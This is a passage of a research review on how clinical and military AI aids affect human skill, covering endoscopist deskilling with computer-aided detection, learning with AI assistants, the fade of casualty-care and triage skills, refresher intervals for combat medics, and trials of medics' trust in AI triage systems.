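Endoscopists who perform worse without AI after using it may have a temporary lapse in attention or effort, or they may have lost skill. In a lapse, the endoscopist still knows how to search the whole screen but has grown used to the AI's boxes and searches less thoroughly without them. An endoscopist who has lost skill can't perform as well as before even when trying hard, and needs practice to get it back. Either can lead to a missed adenoma, but a reminder or a few warm-up cases might cure a lapse and would not restore a lost skill.

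The speed of the fall in the Polish study suggests a lapse rather than a loss of skill. Osmani doubted that doctors with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Romańczyk, who led the study with Budzyń, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, also attributed the fall to reduced vigilance once the AI was off.

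Troya's eye-tracking study offers a possible mechanism, since people who search less with boxes on the screen might keep doing so on days without them. But Troya and colleagues only compared videos with and without boxes, and did not test whether regular users of CADe search less when it is off.

The Japanese results do not fit this explanation well. Those endoscopists also switched between working with and without CADe for three years, yet their unaided detection did not decline. Perhaps they worked without it often enough to keep searching for themselves, or adjusted after an early dip. Or switching may be harmless, and workload or patients may have caused the decline in Poland.

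The Norwegian study also doesn't rule out a brief lapse. It gives one average detection rate for all the procedures endoscopists did after CADe was removed, and for the experienced group these came, on average, about four months after the procedures with CADe. A lapse of a week or two would hardly change that rate. To find one, researchers would have to plot detection procedure by procedure from the day the software is turned off and compare it with that of endoscopists who never had the software. A lapse would lower the rate only briefly, while a lost skill would keep it low for longer.

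Even a short lapse could matter to a combat medic, because if the triage app fails during a mass-casualty event, the medic has to sort casualties right after the app fails, when a lapse would be worst. How often medics should practise without the app also depends on whether the problem is a lapse or a lost skill.

### Endoscopists who trained with CADe

Someone who learns colonoscopy with CADe may never learn to search the colon fully without it. Orzeszko and colleagues tested this with six new endoscopists in Poland, three trained with CADe and three without. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each then did unsupervised and without AI.

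Those who had trained with CADe did better without it, with an ADR of 35.5 per cent compared with 30.3 per cent for the others. They also found sessile polyps, which are flat and easy to miss, in 12.5 per cent of patients compared with 7.1 per cent. They spent about a minute longer on each inspection, although inspection time was missing for 38 per cent of the procedures. Orzeszko and colleagues think they learned to inspect the bowel more carefully from the frequent alerts during training.

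With only three people in each group, differences between the trainees could explain the gap. The 6,000 procedures are enough to estimate each endoscopist's detection rate precisely, but not to tell how the same person would have done with the other kind of training. In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists' detection rates ranged from 22 to 46 per cent before any of them used CADe in the study. One unusually careful trainee could therefore raise a group's average by more than the five points that separated the Polish groups.

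Larger trials have not shown whether endoscopists get worse without AI after using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis published in October 2026, pooled randomised trials that compared trainees and other less experienced endoscopists with and without CADe. None of those trials tested the trainees again after the software was removed.

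## Does learning a task with AI stop people from mastering it?

Learning a task with AI can stop people from mastering it if they use the AI to get answers instead of working them out. In several experiments, people who had relied on AI for answers did worse once it was taken away than people who had practised alone. Those who had asked it for hints or explanations did about as well as the people who had practised alone. Few of these experiments involved medicine, and none involved triage.

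The Polish endoscopists were experts who may have lost a skill they already had. Many combat medics are young and newly trained, and most have seen few real casualties. If medics train with a triage app from the start, they may never learn to triage without it.

Cottingham (2026) describes three ways a team writing in *Nature Medicine* thinks AI could keep medical students from mastering skills. Students may take answers from AI and never learn to reason for themselves, they may not learn when to trust it, and they may stop noticing when they are unsure. Monnerat cautions in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that direct evidence from clinical trainees is still lacking. The best evidence so far comes from other kinds of learners.

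### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for the AI company Anthropic. The 52 participants were software developers, who were given two short tasks that required Trio, a set of programming tools none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code. All the developers were told to work as fast as possible, with a limit of 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

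The developers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, while those who had not averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. Developers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to do so. This is worrying for triage, because a medic who uses an app also needs to recognise when something has gone wrong.

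The AI did not make the developers significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without it did not. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the developers into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
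| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent on the quiz. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the developers who worked without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested or more able. They also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the trial didn't measure what they remembered a month later.

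### Giving up sooner

People may also try less hard once they lose the AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments of about 15 minutes each with 1,222 people. In the first two, people solved fraction problems, and some had an AI model that would give the answer on request. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

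In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems and the others solved 74 per cent. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. This excluded 26 per cent of the people without AI but only 3 per cent of those with it. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to six points, with 71 per cent for people who had used AI and 77 per cent for the others. In the third, which used reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76 per cent and the others 89 per cent.

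People could also skip a problem. In the reading experiment, those who had used AI skipped 8 per cent of the final questions, compared with 1 per cent for the others. In the second fractions experiment, those who had used AI skipped 10 per cent and the others 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Adults are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so part of the decline probably came from people trying less hard. The same may have happened to the Polish endoscopists. The participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they had much less reason to persist than a medic surrounded by casualties would. Liu and colleagues tested people only in the first minutes after the AI was removed, so they could not tell how long the effect lasts.

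The decline was concentrated among people who had asked for answers. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as those who had never had AI. These groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but the AI users had chosen how to use it rather than being assigned a way.

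*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When AI help was made easier to request, people used it more. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. People's scores with AI also overestimated how well they would do without it. An instructor who only sees recruits triage with an app could overrate them for the same reason.

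A school mathematics experiment gives firmer evidence that the form of help matters, because the researchers decided which form students got. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), unrestricted AI improved students' practice scores but lowered their later unaided scores. A version that guided students through the problems largely avoided this harm, though Liu and colleagues describe the same result as only a partial remedy.

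### Trainees in medicine

*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) studied eight radiology residents in Brescia, Italy, who rated lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays, using a scale from 0 to 18. They rated 50 without AI, 50 with AI available on request, and 50 with the AI's rating always on the screen. With AI, they were more accurate and agreed with each other more closely. When the AI's rating was wrong by more than three points, the residents' own errors averaged just under three points, so they did not simply copy its largest errors.

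These results don't show whether the residents gained or lost skill. Savardi and colleagues used "deskilling" to mean failing to overrule the AI's mistakes, which is closer to automation bias. They did not test the residents again with the AI off or compare them with residents who had trained without it.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 82 Saudi dental students to a one-hour lesson on finding tooth decay in X-rays, either with or without an AI system's coloured marks. The next day, 79 of them completed a test without AI. The group taught with AI averaged 27.7 out of 60, and the other group averaged 27.4.

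The AI did no visible harm, but neither group did better than it had on a test before the lesson, so there was little learning for the AI to affect. The paper says the AI lesson made students quicker, but the AI group was already quicker before the lesson, and both groups then cut their time by about four minutes.

AI seems to teach better when trainees practise on many cases and the software is accurate. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, compares two studies of medical students. In one, students who trained with AI on 100 hip X-rays got better at finding fractures. Students in the other study trained on 15 chest X-rays and did no better than a control group. Their software was also less accurate, because it had to look for many different problems.

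AI may also help trainees who have no teacher. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to rate breast ultrasound scans. After training, those who had learned with software averaged 52 points, those taught by an expert 54, and those who had studied alone 38. The groups were tiny, but medics posted far from any doctor often have no teacher either. The new Polish endoscopists who trained with computer-aided detection also did no worse without it.

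### Accountants after seven years of automation

None of these experiments followed people for years. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines a northern European accounting firm that had used software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The software calculated how much value each asset had lost, applied the tax rules and produced a finished report for the tax office. It was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking the reports, although they were legally responsible for them.

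In 2015, after seven years, the firm switched to a system without these functions. The accountants had to do the work in spreadsheets and found they no longer knew how. One with long experience of the task said she felt unsure how to do it. Two others, who had started at about the time the software arrived, had never learned the finer points of the task. The software had apparently deskilled one accountant and kept two others from acquiring the skill.

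The firm had tried to prevent this. The software could display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. One accountant attended outside courses and taught the rest, but a colleague recalled tuning out because the software already handled everything. That trainer left soon after the switch. The others relearned the task slowly by doing it, which a medic can't do during a mass-casualty event.

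The evidence comes from interviews at a single firm, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after. But the case shows how skill loss can go unnoticed while the software works. Neither the accountants nor their managers had realised how dependent they were on the software until it was gone.

### Airline pilots without their computers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

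The 16 pilots could still control the plane well by hand. Flying towards the airport without the autopilot or its on-screen guidance, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They had more trouble holding the right speed during an aborted landing. Only two said they ever practised flying with all of these aids off.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking part of the job. Without the navigation computer, only one completed the route without a significant error. Seven were wrong about the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. They could still operate the older equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

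The researchers also secretly made instruments fail and switched off the warnings for those failures. When the heading indicator failed, 15 of the 16 pilots noticed something odd, but only nine worked out the cause. False airspeed readings led 15 pilots to fly slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Pilots who sometimes practised handling puzzling readings did no better, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar faults.

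Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group, so some of the errors may be unrelated to automation. But they cite a 1971 study in which pilots who stopped flying for four months also kept most of their hand control and lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight. Automation may therefore erode thinking skills by taking away practice. Pilots who said their minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, which suggests that following what the computer is doing may preserve some skill. It could also mean that inattentive pilots make more mistakes with or without automation.

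Applying a tourniquet is mostly a hand skill, but deciding who needs one first is mostly thinking. That thinking seems to fade faster, and it is what a triage app would take over from the medic. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied had learned to fly by hand before they came to depend on automation, and the researchers warn that their reassuring result on hand control may not hold for pilots who get less of that training.

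### When an aid teaches

People are most likely to learn from an aid when they attempt the task first. In training, a recruit could examine a simulated casualty, choose a category, and only then see the app's rating and the casualty's actual injuries. Recruits would then make and correct their own mistakes, as the developers without AI did. If the app rated each casualty first, they could finish the exercise without assessing anyone themselves. Feedback should come from the actual injuries, because recruits who learn only from the app's ratings would also learn its errors.

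Explanations help if learners use them to work something out. The accountants had explanations available for seven years and ignored them. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people who discussed news items with an AI judged them more accurately at the time, but did not learn to spot false ones by themselves. A recruit may learn more if an instructor asks which signs led to the rating, and whether those signs would still support that rating if the casualty were cold or in pain.

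Recruits also need practice and tests with the app off. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests going further and restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. The case for this is indirect, because none of these experiments compared introducing AI early with introducing it late. The restriction would also give recruits less practice with a tool they may later need.

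Instructors can't rely on recruits not to use the app. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35 per cent of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did.

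## How fast do casualty care skills fade, and how often must they be refreshed?

Even without AI, casualty care skills start to fade within weeks of training, and for some procedures most people no longer meet the standard after six months. The US Army requires its combat medics to recertify every two years. Most of the evidence supports a shorter interval, but no study has established how often medics should retrain or be tested.

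Military officials call the loss of medical skill in peacetime the "Walker Dip". *Avoiding the Walker Dip* (Military Health System, 2026) lists training among the ways to prevent it. A medic who spends months on outpatient care between exercises has the same problem on a smaller scale.

### An emergency airway

A surgical cricothyroidotomy is a cut through the front of the neck into the windpipe, for a casualty whose airway is blocked higher up. Medics rarely do one, but a casualty who needs it can die within minutes. In *Retention of En Route Cricothyroidotomy Skills in Novice Providers*, Kraemer, Lopreiato and colleagues (2024) followed up 89 novices who had practised on simulators until they could do the procedure reliably. To pass, a trainee had to finish within 40 seconds and complete at least nine of ten checklist items. Separate, randomly chosen groups were tested after 6, 12 and 24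 months in the same helicopter evacuation scenario. The 24-month group also had a brief refresher several months before its test.

| | After training | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months, with a refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People retested | – | 22 | 14 | 10 |
| Median time | 27.5 seconds | 36.3 seconds | 49.5 seconds | 38.8 seconds |
| Median checklist score | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Met both standards | – | 32% | 14% | 60% |

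These figures give a rough rate of decay. Suppose that everyone passed at the start, and that the share who could still pass then shrank by the same proportion every month. The share would have a half-life, h, which is the number of months it takes to halve:

share still passing after t months = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

At six months the share who passed was 0.318, which gives a half-life of about 3.6 months. At that rate, about 10 per cent would pass at 12 months (0.318 × 0.318 ≈ 0.10). In fact 14 per cent passed, which gives a longer half-life of about 5.2 months for the second six months. This fits the common pattern of forgetting quickly at first and then more gradually. But this study alone can't show that forgetting slowed down, because only 14 people were tested at 12 months and two passed, against an expected 1.4. Only 22 people were tested at six months, so the first half-life could be anywhere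 between about two and seven months.

Trainees lost more speed than accuracy. Their median time rose by a third in six months and by 80 per cent in a year, while their median checklist score fell to eight and stayed there. At six months, missed steps still caused more failures than slowness did, because the typical trainee finished within the 40-second limit but missed two steps. By 12 months, most were also too slow.

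A trainee who fails this test has not necessarily lost the skill. Someone who takes 45 seconds fails, but may still save the casualty. Nearly three-quarters of the 12-month group would have met a 60-second limit.

Six of the ten people in the 24-month group passed, so the refresher probably helped, though there was no comparison group that went 24 months without one. The refresher may only have brought everyone back to standard, after which they forgot at the same rate as before. With a half-life of 3.6 months, 60 per cent of people would still pass 2.7 months after such a refresher. If the refresher took place much more than 2.7 months before the test, it probably also slowed later forgetting.

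### Triage

People forget triage methods within months too, though studies disagree on how much. In *First Responder Accuracy Using SALT after Brief Initial Training* (Lee, McLeod and Peddle, 2015), Canadian paramedic, fire and police students averaged 75 per cent on a written test straight after a 30-minute lesson on SALT. Three months later, they averaged 64.7 per cent on the same test.

All three groups lost a similar amount. Paramedic students' scores fell from 87.0 to 75.4 per cent, fire students' from 80.2 to 71.4, and police students' from 68.0 to 57.8. The paramedic students still did better after three months than the police students did on the day of the lesson. Over-triage was the most common error on both tests. About a fifth of the students did not take the second test, and if they were less interested than the rest, the true decline was larger.

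*Assessment of Knowledge Retention in Military Personnel After Training Courses* (Ghazanfar, Fares and colleagues, 2022) found a steeper fall among 456 members of the United Arab Emirates' armed forces, mostly soldiers with no medical background. They had learned sieve, another stepwise triage method. They averaged 96.8 per cent on 11 written scenarios after the course, 87.4 per cent a month later and 76.1 per cent after two months. Everyone took the later tests because they were compulsory before deployment. Nurses and paramedics lost about as much as soldiers, but there were very few of them. People aged 45 to 54 lost about 24 points, compared with 20 for those under 25.

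The scenarios were different each time, so the later ones may have been harder. A harder final test would explain why scores fell by 9 points in the first month and 11 in the second, even though forgetting usually slows down. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, gave students the same questions twice. The students may have remembered some of them, which would hide part of the loss.

Two other studies found no decline. *Paramedic accuracy using SALT triage after a brief initial training* (Deluhery, Lerner and colleagues, 2011) retested American paramedics four months after a 20-minute lecture on SALT. *Improved and sustained triage skills in firemen after a short training intervention* (Nilsson, Åslund and colleagues, 2015) retested Swedish firefighters six months after an hour of SALT training.

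| | People tested later | Right after training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghazanfar and colleagues | 456 military personnel | 97% | 76% at two months |
| Lee and colleagues | 364 students | 75% | 65% at three months |
| Deluhery and colleagues | 159 paramedics | 83% | 83% at four months |
| Nilsson and colleagues | 51 firefighters | 67% | 67% at six months |

Between the tests, the paramedics' regular refresher training included a 10-minute small-group talk that reviewed the principles of triage. The paramedics were also experienced, as two-thirds had worked in emergency services for more than ten years and half had attended a real mass-casualty event. The study can't show whether the talk or the experience kept their scores up, but the talk is short enough to be worth copying anyway.

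The firefighters' median score rose only from 9 to 10 out of 15 after the lesson, so forgetting everything they had learned would have lowered it by just one point. In addition, 35 of the original 86 did not take the final test.

Nilsson and colleagues contrast their result with a 2013 study by Risavi, Terrell and colleagues, in which emergency medical staff learned Smart, a commercial triage system that uses START. The staff trained with either written scenarios or scenarios acted out by people with simulated wounds, and their skills had deteriorated six months later. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that the triage method or how it was taught could explain why their own firefighters did better.

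Triage skills decline similarly in hospitals. In *Effect of triage training on nurses with Emergency severity index*, nurses learned two triage scales that emergency departments use. Three months later, their accuracy had dropped by about 10 per cent on one scale and 7 per cent on the other, and they over-triaged more patients.

A short lesson can still be worthwhile if people forget part of it. In *Addressing the Triage Training Gap*, Kelly (2026) showed a 22-minute video on SALT to 128 American soldiers with no medical job. They correctly sorted 48.3 per cent of casualties described in writing before the video and 82.1 per cent after it. Under-triage fell from 10.8 to 6.1 per cent and over-triage from 28.0 to 9.9 per cent. Kelly did not retest them later. If they lost ten points in three months, as the Canadian students did, they would still score about 72 per cent, far more than before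 the video.

All of these tests were on paper, without noise, blood or fear. None covered the two-pass method that TCCC adopted in 2025, which relies more on judgment than SALT or sieve does. Even so, the results show how much ordinary forgetting a study of deskilling would have to allow for. Students who had never used a triage app lost ten points in three months, so if medics who use an app show a similar fall, the app might not be the cause.

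### How well medics perform

Tests of serving medics give low scores, but a low score can't show whether the medics forgot a skill or never learned it properly.

In *An Observational Study of Combat Medics' Tactical Combat Casualty Care Medication Administration* (2025), Reynhout, Colesar and Bibbens asked 127 medics with TCCC training to give four common drugs in a simulated emergency: tranexamic acid (which reduces bleeding), calcium, ketamine (a painkiller) and an antibiotic. Medics identified the right drug 85 per cent of the time and the right dose 61 per cent of the time, but gave the drug correctly only 41 per cent of the time. Only 7 per cent got everything right for all four drugs. Junior medics were more likely to know the doses if they had completed Table VIII, a set of Army skills exercises, in the previous six months. This suggests that recent practice helps, although the medics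 who had practised recently may also have come from better-run units.

Nichols and Noury (2023), in *Assessing Baseline Proficiency of National Guard Combat Medics Due for Recertification*, tested nine part-time medics. On average, they answered 2.2 of six questions on current TCCC guidelines correctly. Four applied a tourniquet that stopped the blood flow, confirmed by ultrasound, and two packed a wound properly. Neither experience nor the amount of practice in the past year explained who succeeded, but with nine people, the study could have detected only a very strong link.

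Low scores go back at least to 2000. *MEDIC Training 2000* (Abbott, Byers and colleagues, 2000) tested 284 US Army medics with one to four years' experience. Only 46 per cent passed the hands-on test of assessing a casualty, which required a score of 70 per cent. Among new medics from the standard ten-week course, 38 per cent passed six months after their first test. Another group of new medics had taken an experimental course of the same length and content, but with more emphasis on hands-on practice. Of these, 65 per cent passed, and the group was still ahead at nine months.

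More than half of the experienced medics failed the test, even though they and their supervisors reported that their units trained in life-saving skills weekly or monthly. The content of the training seems to have mattered more than its frequency. At one base, Fort Hood, the researchers introduced a programme of hands-on practice in four core skills. Over the next six months, experienced medics improved on all four skills there but not at the other three bases. The researchers compared whole bases, so something else about Fort Hood could have helped. The Army's medical course has also grown from ten weeks to sixteen since then, so the pass rates are a poor guide to how medics would perform today.

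Any pass rate also depends on where researchers set the pass mark. Mayo Clinic's *SD3 Education Research Study*, a project with five academic centres, looked for validated standards for 21 trauma skills that the US military considers a priority and found few. The team wrote its own checklists and scored 1,511 simulated cases performed by people ranging from novices to experts to set a standard for each skill. The simulations assume the supplies of a forward medical facility rather than a medic's bag. Until there are standards for medics, researchers can't say with much confidence what share of medics are competent.

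Uniformed Services University's *Life-Saving Skills at Risk* (2026) describes a survey of more than 100 Army flight paramedics, who treat casualties in evacuation helicopters. They reported that seeing few patients reduced their confidence, that other duties took up training time, and that refresher courses could be more realistic. The survey did not test their skills, but confidence may be a partial guide, since Reynhout and colleagues found that confident junior medics were more likely to know the right doses.

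### What makes a skill fade faster

How well people retain a procedure depends heavily on how many steps it has. *Skill fade in Military Medical Training* (Maddocks) describes early research suggesting that people can recall up to about seven steps from memory, depending on the procedure's complexity. The US Army Research Institute used this kind of research to build the User Decision Aid, a model for predicting how long soldiers will retain a task. An instructor rates the task on features such as the number of steps, whether they must follow a fixed order, whether there is a time limit, and whether the soldier can use a card or other memory aid. The total score predicts what share of soldiers will still be able to do the task after a given number of months, which helps a unit decide when to practise it.

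A surgical airway would score badly on such a model because it has ten checklist items and a time limit, and the medic can't pause to read a card. START has fewer steps and fits on a card, so a medic should retain it better. A card helps less with the judgment SALT requires about who is likely to survive.

People can forget skills from the same course at very different rates. In *Impact of structured basic life-support course on nurses' cardiopulmonary resuscitation knowledge*, 57 nurses learned resuscitation in a children's department. The share who performed well at resuscitating a patient alone fell from 63 per cent immediately after the course to 16 per cent six months later. For giving breaths with a bag and mask, the share went from 93 to 97 per cent. Resuscitating alone may have faded so much more because it requires a nurse to combine compressions with breaths and keep count.

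Other reviews also find large differences between tasks. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, keyhole surgery skills after six to eight months, and dialysis catheter insertion skills only after more than a year. *Surgery and technical skill decay* finds no single time frame for skill decline in surgeons. The earliest decline it reports came after 11 weeks, in medical students doing the harder keyhole tasks.

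The evidence is less clear on whether hand skills last longer than knowledge. The airline pilots Casner tested still flew well by hand but had trouble keeping track of the flight. Maddocks, however, reports that military motor skills decline faster than knowledge. The kind of hand skill may explain the difference. A pilot makes continuous small corrections and sees the effect of each one, while someone opening an airway has to remember a series of separate steps.

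Doctors can retain their knowledge for years. Maddocks describes a study of 211 Israeli military physicians who took written tests between 3 and 66 months after a trauma course. Half of them had fallen below the 80 per cent pass mark after about 192 weeks, or more than three and a half years. The Emirati soldiers' average had fallen below 80 per cent in two months. The tests were different, but doctors also have much more related knowledge to help them remember. A young medic's retention is probably somewhere between that of these two groups.

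Overlearning means practising a skill beyond the point of getting it right, until it becomes automatic. It doesn't prevent forgetting, though instructors often recommend it for emergency skills. In *Low Frequency, High Complexity* (2025), learners kept practising an ultrasound examination of the heart on a simulator after scoring a perfect 32. After six months without practice, they averaged 19. They then had a period of spaced practice and averaged 26 a month later, still 19 per cent below their best. They could still get the basic views of the heart throughout.

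*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* (2026) reports that beginners who learned to stitch under a microscope kept about 76 per cent of their gain in speed and 68 per cent of their reduction in errors after a year. These figures can't be compared directly with the seemingly much worse results of the airway study, because the two studies used different measures, and a trainee can keep most of a gain and still fall below a strict pass mark.

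Good teaching improves initial skill but does not stop it from fading. Maddocks describes a trial in which 285 German soldiers without medical training learned to insert a breathing tube that sits above the vocal cords. At first, 94 per cent of those who had a practical lesson succeeded, compared with 74 per cent of those who watched a video and 68 per cent of those who heard a lecture. After three months without practice, the practical group's success rate had dropped to 66 per cent, so a medic could not rely on the early advantage lasting.

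Spacing practice over several weeks looks more promising. In *Predictors of change of health workers' knowledge and skills*, Tanzanian health workers took a one-day course on treating bleeding after childbirth, then did weekly drills for six to eight weeks. Ten months later, they retained most of their knowledge and skill. Those who had attended more births in the previous month lost less, probably because they were using the skill. Most medics have no casualties to treat between deployments, so they have to rely on drills to maintain their skills.

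### Two years between certificates

The Medical Center of Excellence's *Army Standards for Executing Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Tiered Training* sets out the current rules. The Defense Department requires active-duty medics to recertify in TCCC at least every three years and within 12 months of a deployment. The Army is stricter and sets different intervals for different roles.

| Role in the active-duty Army | Longest time between TCCC certifications |
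|---|---|
| All soldiers | 12 months |
| Combat lifesavers (soldiers with extra first-aid training) | 12 months |
| Combat medics | 24 months |
| Doctors and other medical providers | 36 months |

The people with the most to remember therefore have the longest intervals between refreshers. This makes more sense for doctors who treat patients every day than for a medic who spends most of the year on routine care and paperwork.

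A medic who misses the recertification deadline can lose the job qualification. *Combat medic specialists maintain skills with recertification training* (Lewis, 2023) describes a two-week course at which reservists practised on mannequins with simulated bleeding and missing limbs. One medic said the course offered hands-on training he did not get at his unit's regular sessions.

Many medics train more often than every two years. The Army has a five-day TCCC refresher, which counts for one year, and units can run a set of skills exercises instead. But the refresher does not renew the certificate, and even a yearly course leaves a long gap. Under the deployment rule, a medic who recertifies 11 months before leaving on a nine-month deployment could still be treating casualties 20 months after that certification.

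Because the TCCC guidelines barely covered triage until 2025, a medic could also have a current certificate but little recent practice in sorting a group of casualties.

### The case for shorter intervals

Most of the research favours refreshers every few months. *Sustainment of medical capabilities for the military critical care flight paramedic* (Keen, 2015) reviewed studies of memory and medical skills and concluded that the two-year cycle was inadequate, because knowledge and skill usually decline substantially within three to six months. According to Maddocks, the decline starts at about eight weeks and peaks at six months. *First aid skill retention of first responders within the workplace* found that some first-aid skills fell to unacceptable levels as early as 30 days after training, although workplace certificates also last two years.

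Kraemer and colleagues recommend refreshing surgical airway skills at least every six months. Judging by their own results, that may not be often enough. The table below is based on the assumptions that every refresher brings everyone back to standard and that the share who can pass then halves every 3.6 months. The last column gives the average share who could pass on a random day, since nobody knows when a mass-casualty event will happen.

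| Refresher interval | Share passing just before the next refresher | Average share passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83% | 91% |
| 3 months | 56% | 76% |
| 6 months | 32% | 60% |
| 12 months | 10% | 39% |
| 24 months | 1% | 22% |

To keep at least 80 per cent of medics up to standard at all times, a unit would need to refresh the skill about every five weeks. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the pass mark was strict and people tend to forget a skill more slowly after relearning it. The figures are also for a difficult procedure that novices had learned on simulators, and may not apply to triage. But even with a half-life of seven months, the longest that fits the six-month result, fewer than one medic in ten would meet the standard after two years.

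Repeated refreshers can improve skills and knowledge even though people forget between sessions. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students' practical scores fell from 16.3 to 14.8 in the two months after a refresher on resuscitating newborn babies. But they arrived at the next refresher knowing more than they had at the start of the previous one, and they began giving breaths after 70 seconds instead of 84. The amount students forgot did not differ significantly between in-person and video refreshers, although the groups were small. *Effectiveness and sustainability of neonatal resuscitation training programs* (2026), a review of similar courses, found substantial decay where health workers had no refreshers, mentoring or regular practice.

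None of this shows which interval is best for triage. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign medics to refreshers every one, three, six or twelve months and test them without warning. Until then, a reasonable choice is to practise difficult, rarely used procedures at least every three months and review triage about as often. Medics can't attend a five-day course that often, but they can spend 10 minutes on a talk like the one given to the American paramedics, or 22 minutes on a video. Units could use the longer courses to give medics hands-on tests and see whether the short sessions are working.

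## How far do findings from hospitals apply to combat medics?

No published study appears to have measured how often combat medics follow wrong AI advice, or whether they triage worse without AI once they are used to it. Some of the closest studies asked medics whether they would hand triage decisions to an AI system, and others gave wrong advice to doctors and army cadets. These studies suggest that medics would make the same kinds of mistakes as hospital staff, but they can't show how often.

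### Would medics let AI decide?

DARPA set up the In the Moment programme to build AI that can make hard triage decisions and to find out when people would trust it. *In the Moment teams begin work to understand how humans can develop* (DARPA, 2023) describes a first phase on triage in small units and a second on mass-casualty events. The programme deals with decisions on which skilled medics disagree, such as whether to treat a wounded attacker before the victim. Turek (2024), who works at DARPA, explains that the programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate such decisions to an algorithm.

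McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They had recruited 75 people, including 52 combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. The researchers first used triage scenarios to measure each person's priorities. These included how much weight participants gave to a patient's blame for the situation, to whether the patient belonged to their unit, and to their own safety, as well as whether they would leave a patient to search for others. Participants then saw the decisions of several AI systems, some with priorities like their own, some with very different ones, and one the researchers had not adjusted.

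People trusted an AI system more when its priorities matched theirs, but the correlation was weak (about 0.22), so the match accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When those willing to delegate had to choose between the matched system and the unadjusted one, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time.

The scenarios had no right answers, so the study could not measure whether medics notice when an AI system is wrong. A system can match a medic's priorities and still misjudge how badly a casualty is bleeding. If medics trust a system more because it matches their priorities, they may also check its assessments less, though McVay and colleagues did not test this.

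Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran similar trials with DARPA in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* explains that participants first worked through desktop scenarios that measured their priorities, then through simulated mass-casualty events in virtual reality. An AI system played a lead medic whose priorities matched or clashed with the participant's. Participants, who learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI, reviewed its decisions and said whether they trusted it enough to delegate to it.

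Hiding the AI from participants kept their opinions of machines out of the results, but it also means the trials can't show how medics treat advice they know comes from software. This may matter less than it seems, because in the earlier experiments that credited the same wrong advice to either a person or a machine, people followed both about equally. A bigger limitation is that Dstl, like McVay and colleagues, measured how willing participants were to delegate, not how accurate they were after receiving wrong advice.

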